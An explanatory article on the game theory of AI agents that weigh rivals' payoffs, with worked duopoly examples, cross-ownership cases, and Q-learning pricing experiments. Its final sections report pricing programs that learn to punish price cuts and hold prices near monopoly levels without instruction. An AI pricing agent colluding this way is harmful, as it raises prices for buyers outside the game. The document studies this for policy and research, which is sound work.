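# Collusion and conformity among AI agents that weigh one another's payoffs

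## What it means for an AI agent to count another agent's payoff

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions towards a goal, such as setting a shop's prices or bargaining over a purchase, without a person approving every step. Most agents in use today run on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. As companies deploy more agents, the agents deal with one another as well as with people, and what one gains then depends on what another does. In game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, a participant's payoff is what it gets out of an encounter. A pricing agent's payoff is usually profit, while in an experiment the payoff may just be points.

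The standard agent of economic theory maximises only its own payoff. Designers can also build an agent with an other-regarding objective, which gives some weight to other agents' payoffs. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) showed that this kind of altruism can make long-run cooperation easier or harder to sustain, depending on the game. When agents do cooperate, their cooperation may harm someone whose payoff none of them counts.

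### Altruists, moralists and inequity aversion

Write π(x, y) for the payoff an agent gets when it does x and its counterpart does y. An altruist maximises

u = π(x, y) + α · π(y, x)

where π(y, x) is the counterpart's payoff and α is the weight on it. At α = 0 the agent is selfish. At α = 1 a dollar for the other counts as much as a dollar of its own. The weight can also fall below zero, and Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, uses the ordinary word for that: spite.

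Homo moralis, Latin for "moral man", maximises something else:

u = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

The first part is the payoff the agent actually gets. The second, weighted by κ, is the payoff it would get if its counterpart acted exactly as it does. In *Homo moralis*, Alger and Weibull connect the second part with Kant's demand that people act only on rules they could will to become universal law, though they reached the formula by working out which preferences natural selection would favour. The formula does not include the counterpart's payoff. But when both players face the same situation, they would earn the same payoff if they acted alike, which is why an agent with these preferences so often behaves like an altruist.

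A third objective depends on the gap between payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed in 1999 that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they themselves are behind. For two players, inequity aversion means

u = own payoff − a · (amount by which it trails) − b · (amount by which it leads)

with b at least 0, below 1 and no larger than a. A player with b = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. A player with a = 4 who is behind will burn a dollar of its own to cost the other 1.25, so this is hardly general benevolence. The formula also needs a reference group, somebody to be ahead of or behind, and Fehr and Schmidt take it to be the other people playing in the experiment. People outside the laboratory do not enter.

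### How an AI system gets such an objective

The most literal method is to write the weight into the reward function, the numerical score that an agent learns to increase by trial and error. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) gave agents the reward (1 − w) · own payoff + w · partner's payoff. Equal weight is w = 0.5 on their scale, which corresponds to α = 1.

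The test game was the Stag Hunt, in which two players who hunt together get 2 each and a player who forages gets 1 whatever the other does. Suppose a player who hunts alone gets 0. A selfish agent then hunts only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its partner will hunt too. An agent that weighs both payoffs equally also counts what its partner would lose by hunting alone, so it hunts if it thinks that chance is at least 25%. Learning agents that weigh both payoffs therefore move towards hunting together from a wider range of starting beliefs. In the two-player simulations, changing one agent's reward in this way worked almost as well as changing both. In a five-player game where the result was only as good as the lowest effort, even having many prosocial agents sometimes made no difference.

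Inequity aversion can be added to a reward in the same way. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), agents averse to earning less than others supported cooperation even in small numbers, because they punished defectors. Aversion to earning more than others worked only when enough of the population had it.

Developers of language models more often use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on selected examples. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, solved economic games for the choices that a selfish agent and a homo moralis would make, wrote out the reasoning, and trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the results. The trained copies learn to reproduce what a maximiser of the formula would do in games like those, but they may not do the same elsewhere.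 Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated too much to serve as a selfish baseline, and it responded weakly to changes in the payoffs. A model can therefore have a nonzero α even if nobody has assigned it one.

The easiest method is to state the agent's objective in words. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a prompt gives each agent a "cooperation tendency" between 0, which stands for its own material payoff, and 1, which stands for fairness and the wellbeing of the group. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses social value orientation, a scale from psychology, for the same purpose. The scale measures how a person trades their own payoff against another's, usually as an angle, with 0° for someone who considers only their own payoff and 45° for someone who weighs both equally.

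A longer text of this sort, a written list of principles to guide a model's choices, is called a constitution. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) compares several. One includes instructions to sabotage opponents and hoard. Another, based on principles of the AI company Anthropic, has a rule on helpfulness that covers "your team" and a rule on harmlessness that covers all other agents, so which agents count depends on the rule.

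Describing the weight in words is also the least exact of these methods. A weight in a reward function is used directly to calculate the reward during training, while a "0.7" in a prompt is text that the model has to interpret. According to the prompt in *Behavior is Not Enough*, the tendency influences decisions without rigidly determining them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that, in experiments on language models generally, classic games probably occur in the training data, changes of wording that leave the payoffs alone can change the behaviour, and models may act differently when they recognise a test. The calculations that follow describe agents that actually maximise the formulas.

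### One prisoner's dilemma, played once

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Inserting these payoffs into the formulas gives the value of each outcome to the player whose move comes first in the row:

| Own move, other's move | Selfish | Altruist | Homo moralis |
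|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 + 3α | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 5α | 3κ |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 − 4κ |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 + α | 1 |

A selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does (it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, but neither can bring it about alone.

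An altruist cooperates with a cooperator once 3 + 3α reaches 5, at α = 2/3. Homo moralis does so once 5 − 4κ falls to 3, at κ = 1/2, if it must choose one move or the other. If it can randomise, cooperating with probability 1/2 at κ = 1/2 is worth 3.125 to it against a cooperator, slightly more than the 3 from certain cooperation. Certain cooperation is then its best choice only when κ is at least 2/3.

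Above these thresholds, the altruist and the moralist cooperate even with a defector, so a selfish counterpart can get 5 every time by defecting. The inequity-averse player is harder to exploit. It cooperates with a cooperator if b is at least 0.4, because a lead of 5 then reduces its utility by at least 2. But it defects against a defector, because cooperating would give it a payoff of 0 and leave it 5 behind.

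### Repetition and the threat of punishment

Most agents that meet in a market meet again. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice each round, remember what the others did, and can respond in kind. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests ways of sustaining cooperation among language models, describes repetition as the best known of them.

How well this works depends on the discount factor δ, the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. An agent with δ = 0.9 values 10 points in the next round as much as 9 points now. Economists often analyse a simple strategy called the grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. If two selfish players both use it, a player who defects gets 5 points instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 2, but then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. One point per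 round, starting in the next round, is worth δ/(1 − δ) now, so the total loss outweighs the gain when δ exceeds 1/2. The lowest value at which the threat works, here 1/2, is called the critical discount factor, δ*.

Now give both players a weight α. The gain from defecting shrinks to 5 − (3 + 3α) = 2 − 3α, because the victim's loss counts. The loss in each later round grows to 2 + 2α, because the other player's misery counts too. Setting the two against each other as before gives

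δ* = (2 − 3α) / (4 − α)

which is 0.50 at α = 0 and 0.37 at α = 0.2. Mild altruists can therefore sustain cooperation with less patience than selfish players need. Spite works the other way, and at α = −0.5 the formula gives 0.78.

At slightly higher values of α, the threat of punishment stops being credible. A threat deters only if the players would carry it out, which here means defecting forever against a defector. An altruist gets 1 + α from doing that and 5α from cooperating instead, so above α = 1/4 cooperating is worth more and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. The temptation to defect disappears only at α = 2/3. Alger and Weibull analyze the same game with all payoffs doubled and conclude that between those two values of α, cooperation is not sustainable at any discount factor. They trace the idea to Bernheim and Stark, who in 1988 compared the altruist to a loving parent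 who cannot credibly threaten a child with even a mild punishment.

That conclusion holds for the grim trigger, the only strategy they analyse, but other threats remain credible in the gap. One is that after a defection the culprit must cooperate forever while the victim defects. At α = 1/2 the culprit would comply, since cooperating with a defector is worth 2.5 to it and defecting is worth 1.5. The victim would also comply, since defecting is worth 5 to it and cooperating 4.5. This threat sustains cooperation when δ is at least 0.2. So moderate altruism removes the most obvious threat and leaves ones that are harder to agree on, particularly for agents that cannot talk. The gap also depends on the payoffs. If the reward is 4 and the punishment payoff is 2, it vanishes, because cooperation needs no threat once α reaches 1/4, while permanent defection stays credible up to α = 2/3.

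For moralists limited to the two plain moves, the grim trigger is credible up to κ = 1/3. At κ = 0.2 it needs a discount factor of 0.375, almost the same as for altruists. These results all assume that each player knows the other's objective. If an agent's weight is set in a private prompt, its counterpart can infer that weight only from the agent's conduct.

### Cooperation, collusion and conformity

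If the two players are the only sellers in a town, cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting the other seller. Mutual defection then corresponds to the Nash price, at which neither seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, and permanent defection is a price war. The arithmetic is the same as before, but economists call successful cooperation between sellers collusion.

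Collusion can be explicit or tacit. Explicit collusion works through messages or an agreement. Tacit collusion uses neither, but keeps prices above the Nash price because each seller expects undercutting to bring retaliation. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes it as coordination to raise prices or profits at the expense of consumers, possible even without an explicit agreement. Buyers pay the same high price either way, but a finding of an illegal agreement traditionally requires proof of direct or indirect contact, as the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017) explains, and tacit collusion normally falls outside antitrust law. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) therefore raises the concern that algorithms could replace explicit collusion with tacit coordination, by giving companies a tool that makes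 direct communication unnecessary.

Two sellers can charge the same high price without colluding, since one may have copied the other. Conformity means choosing something because others chose it, and it requires neither a weight on their payoffs nor a threat. We can distinguish it from collusion by changing what the others do. A colluding seller punishes a rival that undercuts it but would prefer to return to the high price, while a conforming seller matches a price cut as readily as a price increase. In practice, the motives mix. The prompt in *Behavior is Not Enough* invites agents to adjust to what others contributed and to what the group seems to expect, so a generous contribution there could reflect a high cooperation tendency or generous neighbours.

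Altruism also does little to help agents escape a bad convention. In the Stag Hunt above, an altruist who is certain that its partner will forage also forages, because hunting alone would lower its own payoff by a point without helping the partner. Homo moralis with κ above 1/2 still hunts, because it gives enough weight to the payoff it would get if both hunted.

Cooperation and collusion therefore differ in their effects on people outside the game. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone whose payoff the decision-makers do not count. Suppose high prices cost the town's buyers 6 a round compared with a price war. The two sellers gain 2 each, so the town as a whole is 2 worse off. The same payoffs of 3 and 1 could also describe two factories deciding whether to stop dumping waste in a river, but in that case the people downstream would gain from every round of cooperation.

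The altruist's formula treats the sellers and the factories alike, because α multiplies only the other player's payoff. Raising α from 0 to 0.2 means that two sellers need less patience to hold the high price (0.37 instead of 0.50), which is good for them and bad for their customers. A moralist seller doesn't help the buyers either, because it considers what it would earn if both sellers priced as it does, and that favours the high price. The buyers' 6 would matter only if the objective gave buyers their own weight, separate from any weight on the rival's profit.

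## A worked duopoly in which each seller weighs its rival's profit

The two sellers in the town could choose only a high or a low price. In most markets, sellers can also choose prices in between, and buyers respond by buying more or less. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed a simple market with these features in 1838. Two sellers each decide how much of an identical product to bring to market, and the price settles at the level where everything sells. In this example, the price is 1 minus the total quantity, and production costs nothing. If each seller brings 0.3, the price is 0.4 and each earns 0.12.

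The buyers' side of the account is consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they actually pay, added up over all the units. In this market it equals half the square of the total quantity, or 0.18 in the example. Each seller now maximises

u = own profit + α · rival's profit + γ · consumer surplus

where γ is the weight on the buyers. With γ = 0 this is the altruist's objective from before.

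### What one round costs the buyers

Suppose both sellers bring the quantity q, and one of them considers bringing slightly more. Each extra unit sells at the going price, 1 − 2q, but it also pushes that price down. The seller loses q on the units it was already selling. Its rival loses q as well, and the buyers, who buy from both, save 2q. The seller has no reason to change its output when these effects balance:

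1 − 2q = q + αq − 2γq

so each seller brings q = 1/(3 + α − 2γ). The results for five pairs of weights are:

| α (rival) | γ (buyers) | Price | Profit of each seller | Consumer surplus | Total for all three parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.429 | 0.122 | 0.163 | 0.408 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.320 | 0.480 |
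| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Selfish sellers charge more than the product costs to make, because two sellers are too few for full competition. When each also counts half of the other's profit, both produce less to protect the other's profit, and the price rises by more than a quarter. At α = 1 they charge the monopoly price, without communicating, making threats or playing a second round.

The buyers lose much more than the sellers gain. Moving from α = 0 to α = 0.5 raises the sellers' combined profit by 0.023, while the buyers lose 0.059, or 2.6 times as much. At α = 1 the ratio is 3.5. The sellers don't capture all of the buyers' loss, because some people who would have bought at the lower price no longer buy.

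If the sellers also give enough weight to their buyers, the price falls instead of rising. Sellers who give both their rival and their buyers half the weight they give themselves charge 0.2, well below the selfish price of 0.333. At full weight on everyone, the price falls to cost and the total is as large as it can be, but the sellers earn nothing and so could not cover fixed costs such as rent. Because an extra unit saves the buyers twice what it costs the rival, a buyers' weight of γ = α/2 is enough to bring the price back to 0.333, and any higher weight leaves buyers better off than they would be with selfish sellers.

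Sellers can also give buyers too much weight. With γ = 1 and α = 0, the sellers bring 1 unit each and the price falls to −1. A price of zero stands for the cost of production here, so they are selling far below cost. The buyers gain 2 and the sellers lose 1 each, so the total is 0, which is worse than any row of the table. This happens because each seller ignores the loss its extra output causes the other.

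Adding sellers lowers the price less when each gives weight to its rivals' profits. With n selfish sellers the price is 1/(n + 1), so ten of them charge about 0.09. If each of the ten gives every rival's profit half the weight of its own (α = 0.5), they charge about 0.355, which is more than the 1/3 that two selfish sellers charge. The price stays above 1/3 no matter how many such sellers enter. At α = 1, the price is 0.5 for any number of sellers.

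Whether this counts as collusion depends partly on the definition. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, points out that colluding firms usually have to monitor one another and punish deviations. Sellers at α = 0.5 do neither. Their price of 0.429 is above the Nash price for sellers who care only about profit, but it results from their choices in a single round, so there is nothing to enforce. If an investigator tested for punishment by making one seller increase its output, the other would reduce its own output by 0.75 for every extra unit. A selfish seller would reduce its output by only 0.5.

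That makes a lone altruist easy to exploit. Against a selfish rival, a seller with α = 0.5 brings only 0.2 while the rival brings 0.4. The altruist earns 0.08 and the rival 0.16, whereas two selfish sellers would earn 0.111 each. At α = 1 the altruist brings nothing and leaves the rival a monopoly. A developer has no obvious reason to choose such a weight, but even one altruist harms the buyers, who pay 0.4 when α = 0.5 and 0.5 when α = 1.

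### Moralists bring the same quantity

Homo moralis reaches the altruist's quantity by a different calculation. It puts weight 1 − κ on its profit given what the rival actually does, in which case an extra unit earns the price but loses q on existing sales. It puts weight κ on the profit it would earn if the rival did the same, in which case the price would fall twice as far and the loss would be 2q. The weighted average loss is q + κq, which equals the altruist's when κ = α. Two moralists therefore each bring 1/(3 + κ) to market, and the first three rows of the table also apply to them.

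This match extends beyond the Cournot market. Alger and Weibull consider games in which players choose from a continuous range and payoffs are smooth. They show that if all players make the same choice in equilibrium, and that choice is not at either end of the range, it must satisfy the same first-order condition for altruists and for moralists with κ = α. (A first-order condition requires that a tiny change in one's own choice brings no gain.) They add that the conditions ruling out larger changes can still differ between the two kinds of player, so the equilibria need not coincide. In the Cournot market the equilibria do coincide, so a buyer could not tell from the price whether the sellers were altruists or moralists.

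A moralist would treat buyers differently if it were equally likely to be one. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) allows for such games, in which chance assigns the roles and each player's strategy covers every role it might get. A full moralist equally likely to buy or sell would want the rule that is best on average over both roles, which in this market is a price equal to cost. An agent that a company deploys only to sell never faces that uncertainty.

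### Repetition in the quantity market

Now suppose the sellers meet repeatedly, with γ back at 0. Together they can earn at most the monopoly profit of 0.25 per round, by each bringing a quantity of 0.25. Suppose they keep to that quantity under a grim trigger, meaning that if either brings more, both permanently switch to the quantities they would choose in a single round.

A selfish seller that cheats does best by bringing 0.375, which earns it 0.141 instead of 0.125 in that round, but only 0.111 in every later round. It gains 0.0156 once and loses 0.0139 in each later round, so the threat deters cheating if δ is at least 0.529.

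With a weight α on the rival's profit, the same steps give

gain from cheating = (1 − α)² / 64

loss in each later round = (1 − α)² · (1 + α) / [8(3 + α)²]

Both contain the factor (1 − α)², and the reason is the same for both. A seller is tempted to move away from the joint maximum only by the part of the rival's loss that it ignores, 1 − α. The less it ignores, the less it cheats, and the closer the one-round quantities come to the monopoly quantities. Near a maximum, small moves make very little difference, so the gain and the loss each shrink with the square of the distance. When we divide one by the other, the factor cancels and leaves

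δ* = (3 + α)² / [(3 + α)² + 8(1 + α)]

The lowest discount factor that sustains collusion is 0.529 at α = 0, 0.505 at α = 0.5, and close to 0.5 as α approaches 1. Altruism makes collusion easier to sustain here, but the effect is too small to detect.

The required discount factor changes little because two large effects nearly cancel. Weighing the rival's profit makes cheating less tempting, but it also makes the punishment milder. If two sellers with α = 0.5 could bind themselves to punish as selfish sellers do, by bringing 1/3 each for ever, they would need a discount factor of only 0.16. But neither would carry out that punishment, because a seller with α = 0.5 whose rival brings 1/3 prefers to bring 0.25. The punishment they would carry out is so mild that the required discount factor rises back to 0.505.

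The milder punishment does not help buyers. When collusion breaks down, the price falls from 0.5 to 0.333 if the sellers are selfish, but only to 0.429 if they have α = 0.5. Most of the harm from altruism in this market occurs even in a single round, and repetition adds to it mainly by letting sellers who are patient enough raise the price the rest of the way to 0.5.

Giving weight to the buyers keeps the price down even if the sellers collude perfectly. Two sellers with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.5 would agree on a price of 0.25, because under those weights the harm to buyers from a higher price would outweigh the extra profit. That price is slightly above the 0.2 they charge in a single round, but still below the 0.333 that selfish sellers charge when they compete.

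### Repetition when sellers set prices

Online sellers usually set a price and let buyers decide how much to buy. Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician, criticised Cournot's model in 1883 for roughly this reason, and the market in which sellers set prices is now named after him. If the products are identical, all the buyers go to the cheaper seller, and if two sellers charge the same price, each gets half the buyers.

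In a single round, the price between selfish sellers falls to cost, which is 0 here, because at any higher price one of them could take the whole market by undercutting slightly. The same happens between altruistic sellers, provided each cares less about its rival's profit than its own (α < 1). If the market yields a profit of M at some common price, sharing it is worth (1 + α)M/2 to each seller, which is less than the M that a seller gets by undercutting.

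Repetition brings the harm back. When the sellers collude at the monopoly price, an altruist who undercuts gains (1 − α)M/2, which shrinks as α rises. In each later round it loses (1 + α)M/2, which grows, because profits during the price war are zero at any α and the altruist now regrets the rival's lost profit as well as its own. Setting one against the other gives

δ* = (1 − α) / 2

which falls from 0.5 for selfish sellers to 0.25 at α = 0.5. Both markets have the same buyers and the same costs. In the quantity market, caring about the rival softens the punishment together with the temptation. With identical goods and price-setting it reduces the temptation only.

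Many real price-setters are in between, because their products are similar but not identical and a price cut attracts some of the rival's customers but not all. Suppose each seller sells 1, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. The price in a single round is then 0.667 for selfish sellers and 0.8 at α = 0.5, and the collusive price is 1. So altruism raises the price at once, as in the quantity market, and it also makes collusion a good deal easier:

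| α | Quantities, identical goods | Prices, similar goods | Prices, identical goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.516 | 0.450 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.342 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.225 | 0.050 |

The entries are values of δ*, and the two equal ones in the top row match by coincidence. With similar goods, the punishment also weakens in the price market, but less than in the quantity market. This is because a seller's best reply to a price cut is to cut its own price, which pushes prices down further, whereas its best reply to a large increase in its rival's output is to produce less, which limits how severe the punishment gets. A higher α strengthens both reactions.

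A modest weight on the rival's profit could therefore matter a great deal for agents that set prices. These figures describe when collusion is stable once the sellers have reached it, but only experiments can show whether pricing software can reach it without instructions.

### Why altruists make poor enforcers

Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, made their point about weak threats as part of a wider argument that altruism does not always make a group better off. Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, quotes their remark that others may see an altruist as a "softy".

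Their example, which Alger and Weibull solve again, is a game about sharing. Two players each own a different good and need some of both. Each decides how much of their own good to keep and gives the rest to the other. A player's payoff is the fourth root of the product of the amount kept and the amount received, so a player who receives almost nothing does badly however much they keep. Splitting everything equally gives each player 0.71. Selfish players keep as much as the rules allow, 99%, and get 0.32 each. Because this outcome is so much worse than equal sharing, the threat of it sustains equal sharing at any δ above about 0.25.

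If each player puts a weight of 1/9 on the other's payoff, then without an agreement they keep 90% and end up with 0.55. This makes the aftermath of a betrayal less harsh, so the δ needed for equal sharing rises to about 0.33. (Alger and Weibull describe the rise as 40%, but their formula gives about a third.) At α = 0.5 the formula gives 0.39. So in this game each increase in altruism makes cooperation harder to sustain, until the players are complete altruists and no longer want to cheat at all. Cooperation is somewhat harder still to sustain among moralists with κ = α.

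In both the sharing game and the Cournot market, altruism makes cheating less attractive and punishment less painful. The two games differ only in which effect is larger. In the sharing game, a little altruism lets the players avoid a disastrous outcome, so the punishment weakens much faster than the temptation to cheat. In the Cournot market, the outcome without an agreement is not that bad even for selfish sellers, and the two effects almost cancel.

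Povey separates the effects further with a parable about islanders who finish their beers one after another. Each can walk to a bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden, and the island stays tidy because anyone who throws a bottle can expect later ones to land in their own garden. More altruistic islanders are less tempted to throw, but they are also less willing to throw bottles as a punishment, and less afraid of any punishment that benefits someone else, such as a fine that pays for something the neighbours enjoy. Occasionally the bin is so far away that only an almost complete altruist would walk to it without a threat. Povey finds that an intermediate range of altruism works best, and that under fairly mild assumptions a tidy island becomes impossible if altruism is high enough.

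Moralists can be poor enforcers for a different reason. In the Cournot market, their critical discount factor is the same as the altruists', because their gain from cheating and their loss from punishment are both smaller by a factor of 1 + κ. In the Bertrand market with identical goods, they do worse. Altruists can threaten a price war in which both sellers charge cost forever. A moralist in that price war would rather raise its price to the monopoly level, even though it would sell nothing, because it gives weight κ to the profit it would make if its rival did the same. A pair of moralists therefore cannot credibly threaten this price war, which is the simplest kind, though they might find a more complicated punishment that they would carry out.

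In a family or on an island, weak enforcement is a loss because everyone affected belongs to the group. In a market, the buyers are outside the group that cooperates, so they want the sellers' enforcement to be as weak as possible. In the sharing game's terms, they want the sellers to be softies. But how much the buyers gain depends on what replaces the agreement. They gain little if the sellers' threats are weak because the sellers compete gently even without an agreement, as in the Cournot market.

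### Owners with a stake in the rival

Companies have long had objectives of this kind without any altruism. An investor who controls one firm and owns shares in its competitor has a financial reason to care about the competitor's profit. Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel (2006), in *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion*, study stakes that give the holder a share of a rival's profits but no say in its decisions. Microsoft bought about 7% of Apple's non-voting stock in 1997. Gillette acquired 22.9% of the non-voting stock of Wilkinson Sword, a rival maker of razor blades. In the early 1990s General Motors controlled National Car Rental and passively held 25% of its competitor Avis.

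These stakes determine α. Someone who owns half of her own firm and a tenth of the rival gets a fifth as much from a dollar of the rival's profit as from a dollar of her own firm's, so α = 0.2. In a Bertrand market with two firms and identical products, the condition that Gilo and colleagues derive reduces to the formula above, (1 − α)/2. They point out that she can make collusion easier by selling shares in her own firm, without buying any in the rival. If she cuts her stake in her own firm to a quarter and keeps control, α doubles to 0.4 and δ* falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Ford reduced its holding in the car rental company Hertz from 55% to 49% shortly after acquiring a passive stake in Budget, another rental company. If the Budget stake stayed the same, that raised the weight on Budget's profit by about 12%.

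The firms can also own parts of each other. In a numerical example from the same paper, each of two firms owns 25% of the other and has its own controlling shareholder, who owns the remaining 75%. If the firms collude and the market yields 100, each controller receives 50. If one firm undercuts, its controller receives 80 in that round and the other controller receives 20, and both get nothing afterwards. Collusion is stable when receiving 50 every round forever is worth at least as much as receiving 80 once, which requires δ to be at least 0.375, again equal to (1 − α)/2, with α = 0.25.

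Stakes resemble altruism less closely when there are more than two firms. If n altruistic sellers each put weight α on every rival, δ* is (1 − α)(n − 1)/n, so each additional seller makes collusion harder. Stakes can reverse this effect because they form chains, in which one firm owns part of a second that owns part of a third. When every firm holds 10% of every other, Gilo and colleagues find that adding a fifth firm makes collusion harder but adding a seventh makes it easier.

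Their main result is that in this market a larger stake in a rival never makes collusion harder, though it does not always make it easier. If the firms are alike, stakes have no effect unless every firm holds one, because a firm without a stake still gains as much from undercutting, and the others know it. Likewise, one selfish seller among altruists is enough to keep δ* at its old level, whereas in the Cournot market one altruist was enough to raise the price. The condition that every firm must hold a stake depends on equal costs. *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion under cost asymmetries* (Gilo, Spiegel and Temurshoev, 2012) shows that when costs differ, a one-sided investment by the most efficient firm can make collusion easier and also raise the collusive price.

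An earlier paper by Malueg, from 1992, reached a less definite answer. According to Gilo and colleagues, Malueg studied a repeated Cournot market in which two firms hold identical stakes in each other, and found that the stakes could help or hinder collusion. As in the worked example, the stakes make each firm take some account of the harm its cheating does to the other, but they also soften competition after the agreement breaks down. With the straight demand line used here, the first effect is slightly larger. With other demand curves, the second can be larger.

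Gilo and colleagues believe that the first force usually dominates in practice, since firms would otherwise have no incentive to invest in their rivals. This argument is weak if firms sometimes buy such shares simply as an investment, and the worked example suggests that which force dominates depends on how the firms compete. Gilo and colleagues deliberately chose a Bertrand market because it removes the softening altogether, leaving only the effect on temptation. This simplifies the theory, but their finding that investing in a rival "never hinders collusion" is therefore partly a result of the setting.

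Evidence from actual markets would settle more than another model would. Gilo and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Parker and Röller, which found that American mobile phone companies tended to collude more in one market if they had a joint venture in another. *Quantifying the Coordinated Effects of Partial Horizontal Acquisitions* (Brito, Ribeiro and Vasconcelos, 2017) proposes a way to estimate how a partial acquisition changes the minimum discount factor in an industry with differentiated products. A competition authority could use it to estimate the effect of a particular acquisition.

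In a footnote, Gilo and colleagues note that if managers control a firm, pay that depends on rivals' profits may have the same effect as owning shares in those rivals, and they suggest that executive pay should get similar antitrust scrutiny. Such pay is the paper's closest counterpart to an AI agent's objective, because a weight on the rival's profit in a pricing agent's reward function creates the same kind of incentive. To examine that weight, an authority would need access to the reward function, or to the prompt if the developer wrote the weight there.

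## Pricing agents told only to earn profit

Altruistic sellers charge high prices partly because each counts the other's losses. To judge how much this raises prices, we need to know what sellers charge when α is 0. The clearest case is a program rewarded only for its own profit. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two such programs set prices against each other for hundreds of thousands of rounds, and the prices settled well above the Nash price.

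Most of the later experiments described here reuse their market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Buyers choose between the two products and buying nothing, and the share who buy from seller 1 is

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices and the final 1 stands for buying nothing. The Nash price is 1.47, and a single owner of both products would charge 1.92.

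### How two Q-learning programs hold a price up

The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning based on a table. Each row of the table stands for one pair of prices that the two sellers might have charged in the last round, and each column for a price the program might charge now. With 15 possible prices there are 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, discounted at δ = 0.95, that will follow from charging that price in that situation. After every round the program updates the one cell it used. In the main experiment the rule is

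new estimate = 0.85 · old estimate + 0.15 · (profit just earned + 0.95 · best estimate in the new row)

The rival's profit does not appear in it, so α is 0 by construction.

At first each program picks prices at random, so last round's prices don't help predict what the rival will do next, and neither program can retaliate. As the share of random choices shrinks, each program's behaviour in a given row becomes predictable enough for the other to learn from.

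Suppose two programs have settled at 1.78, the most common outcome among pairs that ended up charging the same price. Each earns 0.323 a round, so staying there is worth 0.323/(1 − 0.95) = 6.46. If one of them cuts its price to about 1.60, it earns 0.355 in that round. But the next round starts from a different row of the table, and in that row the rival charges about 1.54. The program that cut its price now does best to charge something similar, which leaves each with only 0.250. Even if both went straight back to 1.78 afterwards, the cut would be worth

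0.355 + 0.95 · 0.250 + 0.95² · 6.46 = 6.42

which is less than 6.46, so the program leaves its price alone. In the experiment the return to the old price took several rounds, and the loss was larger, at 3% to 4% of discounted profit. No programmer wrote the reply of 1.54. It persists because when one program charges a low price, the other also does better with a low price, and both can then move back up to the rows with the highest estimates.

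Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. In the main setting, the programs' profits ended up 85% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level. This figure stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Random entry and exit by one of the firms lowered it the most, to below 60%.

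A typical session needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is eight years at one price change every five minutes. Firms could train their programs in a simulation first, but the training carries over poorly to new rivals because most of what a program learns concerns the particular rival it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the extra profit dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time.

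### Collusion or a failure to learn

Software can also set high prices by mistake. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning programs in a Cournot market produced less than the Nash quantity, and called this collusion. But when they tested programs with no memory and no concern for the future, which cannot punish rivals, those produced even less. Calvano and colleagues suspect that such programs had failed to find their best strategy. They think the difference between collusion and a failure to learn matters for policy, because firms would soon drop software that performed badly.

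Without memory, Calvano and colleagues' programs earned little more than the Nash profit. Lowering the discount factor δ also reduced the extra profit, to 16% at δ = 0.35, slightly below the roughly 0.4 that the grim trigger requires in this market. The extra profit then rose a little as δ fell further, which no theory of punishment predicts. The researchers attribute the rise to a side effect of the update rule, which replaces old estimates faster when δ is low.

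The most direct test forced one program in a settled pair to cut its price for a single round. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. No pair learned the grim trigger strategy of permanently punishing any price cut, which an early random experiment would have set off.

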